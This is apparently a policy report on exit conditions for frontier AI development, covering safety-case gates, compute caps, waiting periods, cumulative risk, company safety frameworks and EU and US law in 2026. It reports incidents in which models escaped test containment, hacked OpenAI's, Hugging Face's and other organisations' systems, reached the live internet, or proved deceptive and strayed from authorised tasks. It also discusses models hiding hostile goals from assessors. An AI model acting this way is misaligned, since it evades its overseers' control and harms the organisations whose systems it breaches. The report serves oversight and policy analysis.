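The marginal risk test is even harder to defend for loss of control. If one company has a model that might escape its control, a second such model elsewhere adds another chance of disaster, and the first doesn't make it safer. An exit condition for ruin should therefore use a fixed baseline, such as the risk without any frontier models released after a stated date. Companies could still use marginal risk to choose between two ways of releasing a model, as long as total risk stayed below a fixed limit.

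### Gates, caps and waiting periods

Most proposals for slowing or stopping frontier development now use one of three designs. A safety-case gate blocks a step until the developer has shown that the step is safe enough. A compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use to make its models more capable. A waiting period delays the use of a new model to build the next one.

#### Safety-case gates

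A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as a way for developers to explain their decisions, and notes that other industries already rely on them. In the version that Westover criticises, outside auditors examine the case, and if they aren't convinced, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

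A limit on risk is attractive because the developer has to provide the evidence and because the restriction depends on the danger itself, whereas a cap or a fixed wait would slow safe and dangerous work alike. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, call such a limit, enforced by outside assessors, their best guess at the ideal system. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and could move faster whenever the evidence of safety was good.

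Westover mainly objects that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability that a model is hiding hostile goals. To bring this down to 0.1%, the assessor needs evidence that is about 250 times more likely if the model isn't hiding hostile goals than if it is. Good behaviour in tests can't provide that evidence if a hostile model would also behave well. Westover expects that assessors will be under heavy pressure to approve models and will fall back on unprincipled judgements, so companies will carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

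He also thinks a gate may stop development too late. Thieves could steal the methods of a company close to building a dangerous model, even if the company never deployed the model. A gate might also discourage companies from running tests in which their models could misbehave. But he acknowledges that a gate might instead hold up development for too long.

Both articles come from the AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, and the disagreement between them is smaller than it seems. Lifland and colleagues had also warned that a risk limit would need more preparation and might be hard to run competently. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The best argument for starting with gates anyway is that assessors may only learn to judge safety cases by judging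 them, but it would be unwise to rely on their first attempts as the only protection.

#### Compute caps

A compute cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log everything they run on their chips, classify it, and publish the result after an outside audit. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable. Capping that share at 15% would force the company to move more than three-quarters of that computing power to other uses, such as serving customers or safety research.

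The measurement is difficult because much research makes models both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean count all such work as capabilities research. Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 other projects, picked at random, so that outsiders could check whether the company was misclassifying its work. Larsen and Dean concede on the proposal's website that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think more checks could keep the error to about 6%.

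They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research done by AI rapidly accelerates, by about a year. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put more durable measures in place.

#### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets a company train a new model but not use it immediately for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggested allowing only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier, and Westover suggested six months as a stopgap. A freeze is stricter because it permanently bars models above a chosen level of ability from AI research.

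*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates caps as about as good as waits and freezes, or slightly better. It recommends combining them if possible, because a cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a wait or a freeze come later and last longer. If one approach is much easier to introduce, it recommends pursuing that one.

### How much time a wait would buy

Amodei has proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these waits would achieve. The estimates use two milestones: a superhuman AI researcher, which would be as good at AI research as the best people and could automate it completely, and an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

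| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental model improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The estimates for the shorter wait assume it stays in force throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. A law that took effect later, or covered only large jumps in ability, would presumably gain less time.

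Delaying a pretraining run (the first and usually largest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continues does much less. The model's median estimate of the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Researchers can use the six weeks to improve the methods they will use next.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to look further ahead and find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and on these estimates a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

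All these figures depend on one model of how AI speeds up AI research. They also come from people who mostly want stronger measures, and Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible. If new models contribute less to research than the group expects, waiting to use them would delay progress even less, but the explosion it is meant to delay would also be smaller.

Extra time reduces the risk only if people use it well. In Gan's model, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces that to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. A 51% risk is still terrible, and the figures depend on safety research being productive. But they suggest that a compute cap's value depends heavily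 on where the computing power goes.

### Which designs can end a series?

A fixed waiting period can't end a series of releases. If developers wait 14 days before each of fifty releases, they spend 700 days waiting but still make all fifty. The total risk falls only if they use that time to make the releases safer. A freeze is stricter, but it only restricts the tools researchers may use, so people could still design better models themselves with help from older ones.

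A cap on the share of computing power also only slows the series. If a company's total computing power doubles every year, 15% of it in about 25 months will equal 64% of today's total. Westover's suggested limit of 10% of what companies were spending at the end of 2026 would stay fixed, but better algorithms could still produce more capable models within it. A cap of zero would halt new capabilities research for as long as it lasted. Since it would apply regardless of the evidence, somebody would need to decide separately when to impose and lift it.

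A safety-case gate can end a series of gambles, because a developer that never produces a convincing case never gets permission for the next step. This works only if stopping is the default. If the developer may proceed unless the auditors object by a certain date, the next step will go ahead whenever the auditors miss that date.

Even a strict gate can let risk accumulate if it limits only the risk of each separate step. Lifland and colleagues give a limit of 1% existential risk a month as an example of what a government might set. A company that stayed just below that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year and 45% over five years. To limit the total, every approval would have to count toward a fixed cap on cumulative risk, and the gate would have to close when the cap was reached.

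The gate also has to catch dangerous models. Over fifty steps at 1% risk each, a gate that prevented nine in ten disasters would reduce the total risk to 4.9%, but one that prevented only half would leave it at 22%. Since nobody knows how well today's assessors would do, it seems sensible to impose a cap or a long wait now, and to rely on gates only once assessors have shown that they can find serious faults. Westover similarly proposes immediate limits on AI research while scientists develop better ways to assess risk.

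### Starting again

People who expect great benefits from AI fear a stop that might never end. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period of low investment and slow progress. Recent growth has depended on investors' confidence, which would be hard to restore. In this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

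In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace finds it strange to fear that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She thinks this is unlikely, because people probably won't forget about something so valuable. She seems right about the very long run. Investors might well withdraw for several years, which would be costly, but the knowledge of how to build AI would remain.

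A clear resumption condition would help with both worries. Investors could judge how far away resumption was, and safety researchers would know what they had to achieve. For example, a government could let development resume once outside testers had shown that they could find hidden faults. It could secretly train harmful tendencies into 59 models and have the testers examine them. If the testers found the fault in every model, the government could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in twenty faults of that kind. But faults that arose naturally in a more capable model might be much harder to find than planted ones, so the result might not apply to them.

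## What AI companies have promised and done

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised something close to an exit condition. They agreed to name the level at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

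The promise was voluntary, and each company could choose its own level. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish the details in a safety framework. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published shortly before that meeting, said the company remained committed to the promises it had made at the earlier summit.

### Twelve frameworks and their scores

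By December 2025, twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published a frontier safety framework. None was Chinese, although Zhipu had signed in Seoul. Researchers from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

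Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best combined score 75%. (The four groups seem to count equally, because the best combined scores of 75%, 54%, 47% and 39% average just under 54%.)

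The assessors wanted each company to commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it couldn't bring its safeguards up to the required standard. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider", which let them keep their promises without pausing. They also often left unclear who had the final say.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

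These scores measure what companies have written, and some companies may behave better than their documents require. The assessors acknowledge that their scoring is partly subjective. But when a document is this vague, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept to it.

### What the documents commit companies to now

The assessors found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. At least two of the twelve have changed their policies since. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so its top score applies to a stricter policy than its current one. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI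 safety standoff* (2026), most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical.

The table compares OpenAI's two documents with Anthropic's most recent statements about stopping and waiting. The first row gives the general pattern in the twelve frameworks from 2025, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Commitment | Trigger | Action | Who decides | What lets work go on | Limit on cumulative risk | Exception for rivals |
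|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve frameworks (December 2025) | Thresholds, often in subjective terms | Often only "may consider" a pause | Often unclear | Often safeguards the company has yet to develop | Acceptable risk poorly defined even for one model | Several companies measure risk relative to competitors |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A model reaches the Critical level | Halt further development | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee | OpenAI specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | None | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
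| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels | Do not deploy the model | OpenAI, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Extra safeguards reduce the risk enough | None | None |
| Amodei's promise (November 2026) | Anthropic stops believing that AI can be safe | Stop | Not specified | Not specified | None | None |
| Anthropic's experimental wait (November 2026) | Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" | Keep it out of research on more capable models | Anthropic | 14 days pass | None | None |

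OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to a complete exit condition. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. The levels describe abilities that outsiders could in principle test for. For example, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

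OpenAI also holds one of its baselines fixed. For the High level in biology and chemistry, it compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools.

The self-improvement trigger could fire late, though. In one version, it fires once AI has sped up research so much that a new generation of models takes about four weeks, a fifth as long as in 2024, and this pace has lasted several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations by then. The other version fires when AI becomes a superhuman research scientist, which should happen earlier but may be harder to recognise.

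The condition for resuming development is even weaker. OpenAI can continue once it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

The exception for rivals could lower the standard further. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. OpenAI said it would not make such changes lightly and would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Even so, a fixed baseline offers less protection if one reckless competitor can loosen the requirements for everyone else.

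### Does any company add up the risk?

OpenAI assesses risk one model at a time. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm from a model would be, takes safeguards into account, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It uses experience with earlier models as evidence, but the risk it accepted for those models doesn't reduce the amount it may accept for the next one.

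OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that released more capable models often enough could always give that reason, leaving each model's risks unreviewed.

The same framework requires OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. The number of releases would fit naturally among these conditions. For instance, OpenAI could write that its reasons cover the next five models of this kind, and that a sixth needs a new assessment of the whole series.

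Neither Amodei's promise to stop nor the 14-day wait depends on how many models Anthropic has already released. The frameworks the other companies had in December 2025 gave them little basis for tracking cumulative risk, because a company can't total the risk from fifty models if it hasn't defined how much risk one model may carry.

### OpenAI's summer: an incident and a threshold

OpenAI stopped or slowed some of its work several times between July and October 2026, for different reasons. The first stop followed the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

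OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and shut it down. In late July it began a two-week pause in training, which Fortune (2026) describes as the company's first pause in any of its development over safety. According to the Inquirer, chief executive Sam Altman said, "We always said we would take action" if capabilities seemed to be outstripping safety. His statement expresses an intention but sets no threshold for acting, so the pause was a decision OpenAI made after an incident.

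OpenAI resumed work after strengthening its research environments, attacking them to look for weaknesses, and extending its monitoring. These are sensible requirements, but OpenAI announced the pause only on August 18, after it had ended, so outsiders could not compare the results with a condition set beforehand.

In the second case, OpenAI did follow a written rule. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. This was more cautious than a literal reading of the rule demanded, because OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was Critical.

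However, the framework calls for a halt, and OpenAI only slowed down. It let Astra training and evaluation continue where they met its new security standard and put many other workloads on hold. This may well have complied with the framework, which allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. The episode also shows that a company can quickly meet a condition for resuming development when it writes that condition itself.

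On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The threshold allowed OpenAI to release the model after adding safeguards, and it did not bring the series of models any closer to an end.

The written rule also did not cover the more serious event, the attack on Hugging Face. The framework requires a halt only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the attack, and the company had not placed any earlier model at that level.

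In August, OpenAI also adopted a much smaller rule that has nearly all the parts of an exit condition, including a clear trigger, deadline and action, and a default of stopping. Automated monitors watch the training and testing of its stronger models and send a top-priority alert if they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

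### The September pause

The new monitoring soon detected a real incident. On September 20, a model training on a search task with an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. 北京商报, a Beijing business newspaper, reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped the training run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

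Stopping the affected run was the kind of response the 30-minute rule called for, but the wider pause was another decision made after an incident. OpenAI first stopped the run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, according to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as usual.

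OpenAI paused because its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. Once that assumption failed, the safety case no longer supported continuing. Safety cases should work this way, and a company could turn this into an exit condition by stating in advance that it will stop training whenever a listed assumption proves false.

OpenAI's condition for resuming training was better than the one in August because OpenAI published it during the pause. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then test the system again by attacking it, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). But OpenAI would judge the results itself. The company put the condition more loosely in a statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026), saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

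The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures address the network gap and the difficulty of stopping a model quickly.

They don't address the model's tendency to look for gaps. The affected run had already penalised this kind of escape, according to 北京商报, but the model tried it anyway. OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more alignment measures instead of restarting that one. That seems wise, but the published condition for resuming didn't require it. A company could have met the condition by closing the gap and continuing to train the same model.

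OpenAI also said it expected to pause again as AI develops. It could describe now what would cause the next pause.

### A shelved model and new reviews

On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The newsletter article *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (Moveable Feed, 2026) called the decision one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing development because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour.

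Of all OpenAI's decisions to stop, this one is the best evidence that a test can block a release. OpenAI apparently set a standard before it ran the tests, and the model failed to meet it. No accident prompted the decision, and the company had a strong commercial reason to go ahead. But the decision applied to one model, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, and wrote in September that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. But if each review starts afresh, OpenAI could approve a hundred models in a row without assessing their combined risk.

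In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A fixed limit would be an exit condition, because developers would have to stop when they reached it. However, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the proposed limits as evolving, and a limit that rises with each generation of models would not require developers to stop.

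### Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause

Anthropic used to have the firmer commitment of the two companies. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause on its own, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In November, Amodei made a broader case against pausing. He called it infeasible and undesirable because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely.

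He also believes a leading company can improve the whole industry. He writes that if talented people choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, other companies soon become interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for a company at the front, and that being at the front also speeds up the field.

Critics think the company has used such arguments to excuse the race it warns about. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision and said more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote of the two leading companies, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

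Whether it does any good for one company to stop alone is a separate question. The old commitment was flawed as an exit condition because Anthropic, which made it, could also withdraw it. Such a commitment has to withstand competitive pressure. Anthropic did at least change its policy openly, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it.

The company can still be cautious about a particular model. In April 2026 it gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected technology and security companies because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that no other AI company had taken this approach with a new model.

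### From no pause in August to a delay in November

While OpenAI was slowing down in August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safety measures held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This is only a partial exit condition, because it implies that Anthropic might have to pause if the measures failed but doesn't define a failure or specify the company's response.

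Anthropic had already disclosed in late July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests at an outside evaluator, which had set up its network isolation wrongly. The incidents show that the models would go beyond their test environment when they had the chance, though not that Anthropic's own containment had failed. Anthropic responded by moving about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and pausing non-essential training.

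In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model until at least January 2027 to address safety and security concerns. Amodei stressed that the delay was proactive and that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted it. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that such delays put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's decision deserves some credit because it accepted that disadvantage when nothing had gone wrong.

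But the condition for resuming pretraining is a date, "at least January", which allows a longer delay without specifying what Anthropic would have to find in December to choose one. If the company begins pretraining in January, outsiders won't know whether it resolved its concerns or just waited until the date. Other research can continue in the meantime, and the estimates in the previous section suggest that delaying pretraining alone gains very little time.

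The 14-day wait has the same limitation. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and the company decides which models qualify. Amodei fairly describes the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### What would make Anthropic stop?

Amodei's most important promise is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The promise fits his reasons for continuing, because there is little point in beating an authoritarian state to a technology that would also destroy the winner. But it is hard to know what would convince the company that AI cannot be built safely.

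Anthropic could think that its next model was more likely than not to cause a catastrophe and still believe that someone with better methods could make a safe one. On a literal reading, the promise wouldn't apply in that case.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. A 10% risk spread evenly over the decade is a little over 1% a year. Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best, but adds that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". It is unclear what would trigger the promise if this level of risk and the lack of a plan do not.

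One possible answer is to name results that would show research was not solving the problem. Anthropic could promise to stop training more capable models if outside testers with full access kept missing hidden faults that other researchers had planted, or if serious deception failed to become rarer over three successive models. It could also set a date by which it expected to have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and stop if it had none by then. Any of these conditions might be badly chosen, but people inside and outside the company could agree on whether it had been met, which they can't do when a condition depends on what someone believes.

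The promise also doesn't define "we." It could mean Amodei, in which case the decision depends on one person's opinion, or it could mean the board or the staff, who may disagree, as Hubinger's and Coxon's remarks suggest. Anthropic is also heading for a stock market listing, which will give whoever decides more and more reason to avoid concluding that its main product can't be made safe.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has come closer to saying that the time is near. Three days after Astra's release, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He attached no date or test to "much longer", so companies could keep releasing new models and say each time that the limit is still ahead.

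### The case for judgement

The companies have good reasons not to rely on fixed rules alone, one of which is that tests can miss a model's abilities. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. A company that uses judgement can treat a model as dangerous before the tests prove it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

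Rules also become outdated. OpenAI wrote most of its framework before its models could act on their own for long, and the framework's Critical threshold did not cover the models that attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped only when a model crossed a written threshold, it might have kept training through the worst incident of the summer. The company also cites the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

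The SaferAI researchers accept that leaving room for judgement may be pragmatic when the science is so uncertain, but object that it prevents outsiders from checking a company's plans before the danger arrives. A company that decides everything case by case may make good decisions for years without anyone being able to predict whether its next decision will be good.

The companies' arguments are much stronger for letting a company stop when no rule requires it than for letting it continue when a rule requires it to stop. Because tests are uncertain and some dangers are unforeseen, a written condition will probably miss something, so a company should treat its conditions as a minimum and add to them as it learns.

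OpenAI's 30-minute rule already makes stopping the default for individual jobs. A company could apply the same default to a whole series of models by agreeing not to start the next large training run until someone has shown that the total risk of the series, including the new run, is still within a published limit.

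## What governments require

A company can withdraw a promise to stop, as Anthropic did in February 2026, more easily than a government can repeal a law. But no law in the European Union or the United States sets a level of danger at which every frontier developer must stop, and none limits the combined risk of a series of models. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Must developers say when they would stop? | Can an authority block or reverse a step? | Does it cover training and internal use? | Does it look across steps or developers? |
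|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Signatories of the code must, at a level they choose | Yes, for models on the European market | Partly | No total |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No | Internal use, through regular summaries | Yearly report on incidents from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | No | Much as in California | Yearly report on large developers |
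| White House accord | Voluntary | No | No | Training and deployment | No total |
| US export controls | Used on two models in June 2026 | No | Yes | Used only on released models | No |

### Europe lets companies draw the line

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

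A code of practice from July 2025 sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter contains the closest thing to an exit condition in any of these regimes. It names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The company then explains which tiers it would accept, with a safety margin in case its tests are wrong. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must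 add safeguards and assess the model again, or keep it off the market.

Under the code, stopping is the default, which is a large improvement on a policy that "may consider" a pause. But the company still chooses the tier and judges whether its own model has reached it. Each judgement covers only one model, so nobody has to add up the risk across models. The code also has the same exception as OpenAI's review schedule, for developers about to release a more capable model.

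The Commission doesn't have to accept the company's judgement. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. The panel may also notice a pattern across several companies, but the Commission's remedies apply to particular models.

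A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. That would not have deterred the company in the earlier example, which was $9 billion better off releasing its model than withholding it, but losing the European market might have.

The EU's AI Act is weaker on steps before a release. It exempts research, testing and development on a model that isn't yet on the market, although a developer that later sells the model must also address risks from its development. A company that used a model only for its own AI research, and never sold it in Europe, might fall outside the Act altogether. Such a model could be more dangerous than anything on sale, especially if it were used to design its successor.

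### California and New York enforce what companies write

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and which safeguards it uses. It must also describe how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

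SB 53 does not require a framework to include an exit condition. But if a company writes one, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The promises companies made in Seoul carried no such penalty.

Unfortunately, this also rewards vague promises, because a company can hardly break a framework that says "we may consider halting" instead of "we will halt training." A company may also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in less than eleven minutes, so the embarrassment of a violation would probably hurt it more than the $1 million fine.

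SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. This leaves out both the gradual weakening of institutions in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and the total risk from many models that each look unlikely to cause such an incident. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary of incidents reported by all developers. This could help researchers count near misses across the industry, if companies agree on what a near miss is.

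New York's RAISE Act came closer to including an exit condition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new state office will oversee them, and repeat offenders will face fines of up to $3 million.

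The lost prohibition was flawed because "unreasonable" is vague and a court would have considered each release separately. But it would have let someone outside the company decide that a release was too dangerous, which neither state's law does now.

Congress could still override both. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes proposals that the White House sent to Congress in March, which include pre-empting state AI laws and not creating new regulators. In November, Amodei said pre-emption was still "hotly debated".

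### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord concerns ordinary frontier models despite its name.

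*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should check the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

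The accord covers training more plainly than the European rules do. But if an auditor found that a company's monitoring had failed, the accord would only expect the company to repair it, and training could continue in the meantime. No government body can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves.

The outside check may also be weaker than it sounds. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells such assessments points out that the accord never defines who may carry them out or what makes them independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its worst risks out of the audit. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, but the accord does lack these definitions. Wheeler (2026) similarly complains in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that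 the companies remain free to define how far oversight of their work extends.

The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", whereas Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text leaves open the possibility that laws will follow. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and they could use those meetings to add up the industry's risk, though the accord does not call for this.

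### A licensing system without a licensing law

The American government has shown that it can reverse a release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials examine new models before their public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order in early June invited developers to join a voluntary review and stated that it was not intended to create "mandatory governmental licensing". On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced Anthropic to remove them from public access.

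Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The broad launch was approved on July 8. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that a company can hardly call such a request voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but its account of the events strongly supports that conclusion.

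The administration finished a framework for these reviews in early August but kept it private, so nobody outside the process knows what standard a model has to meet. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework to be published so that Congress could use it to write its own rules.

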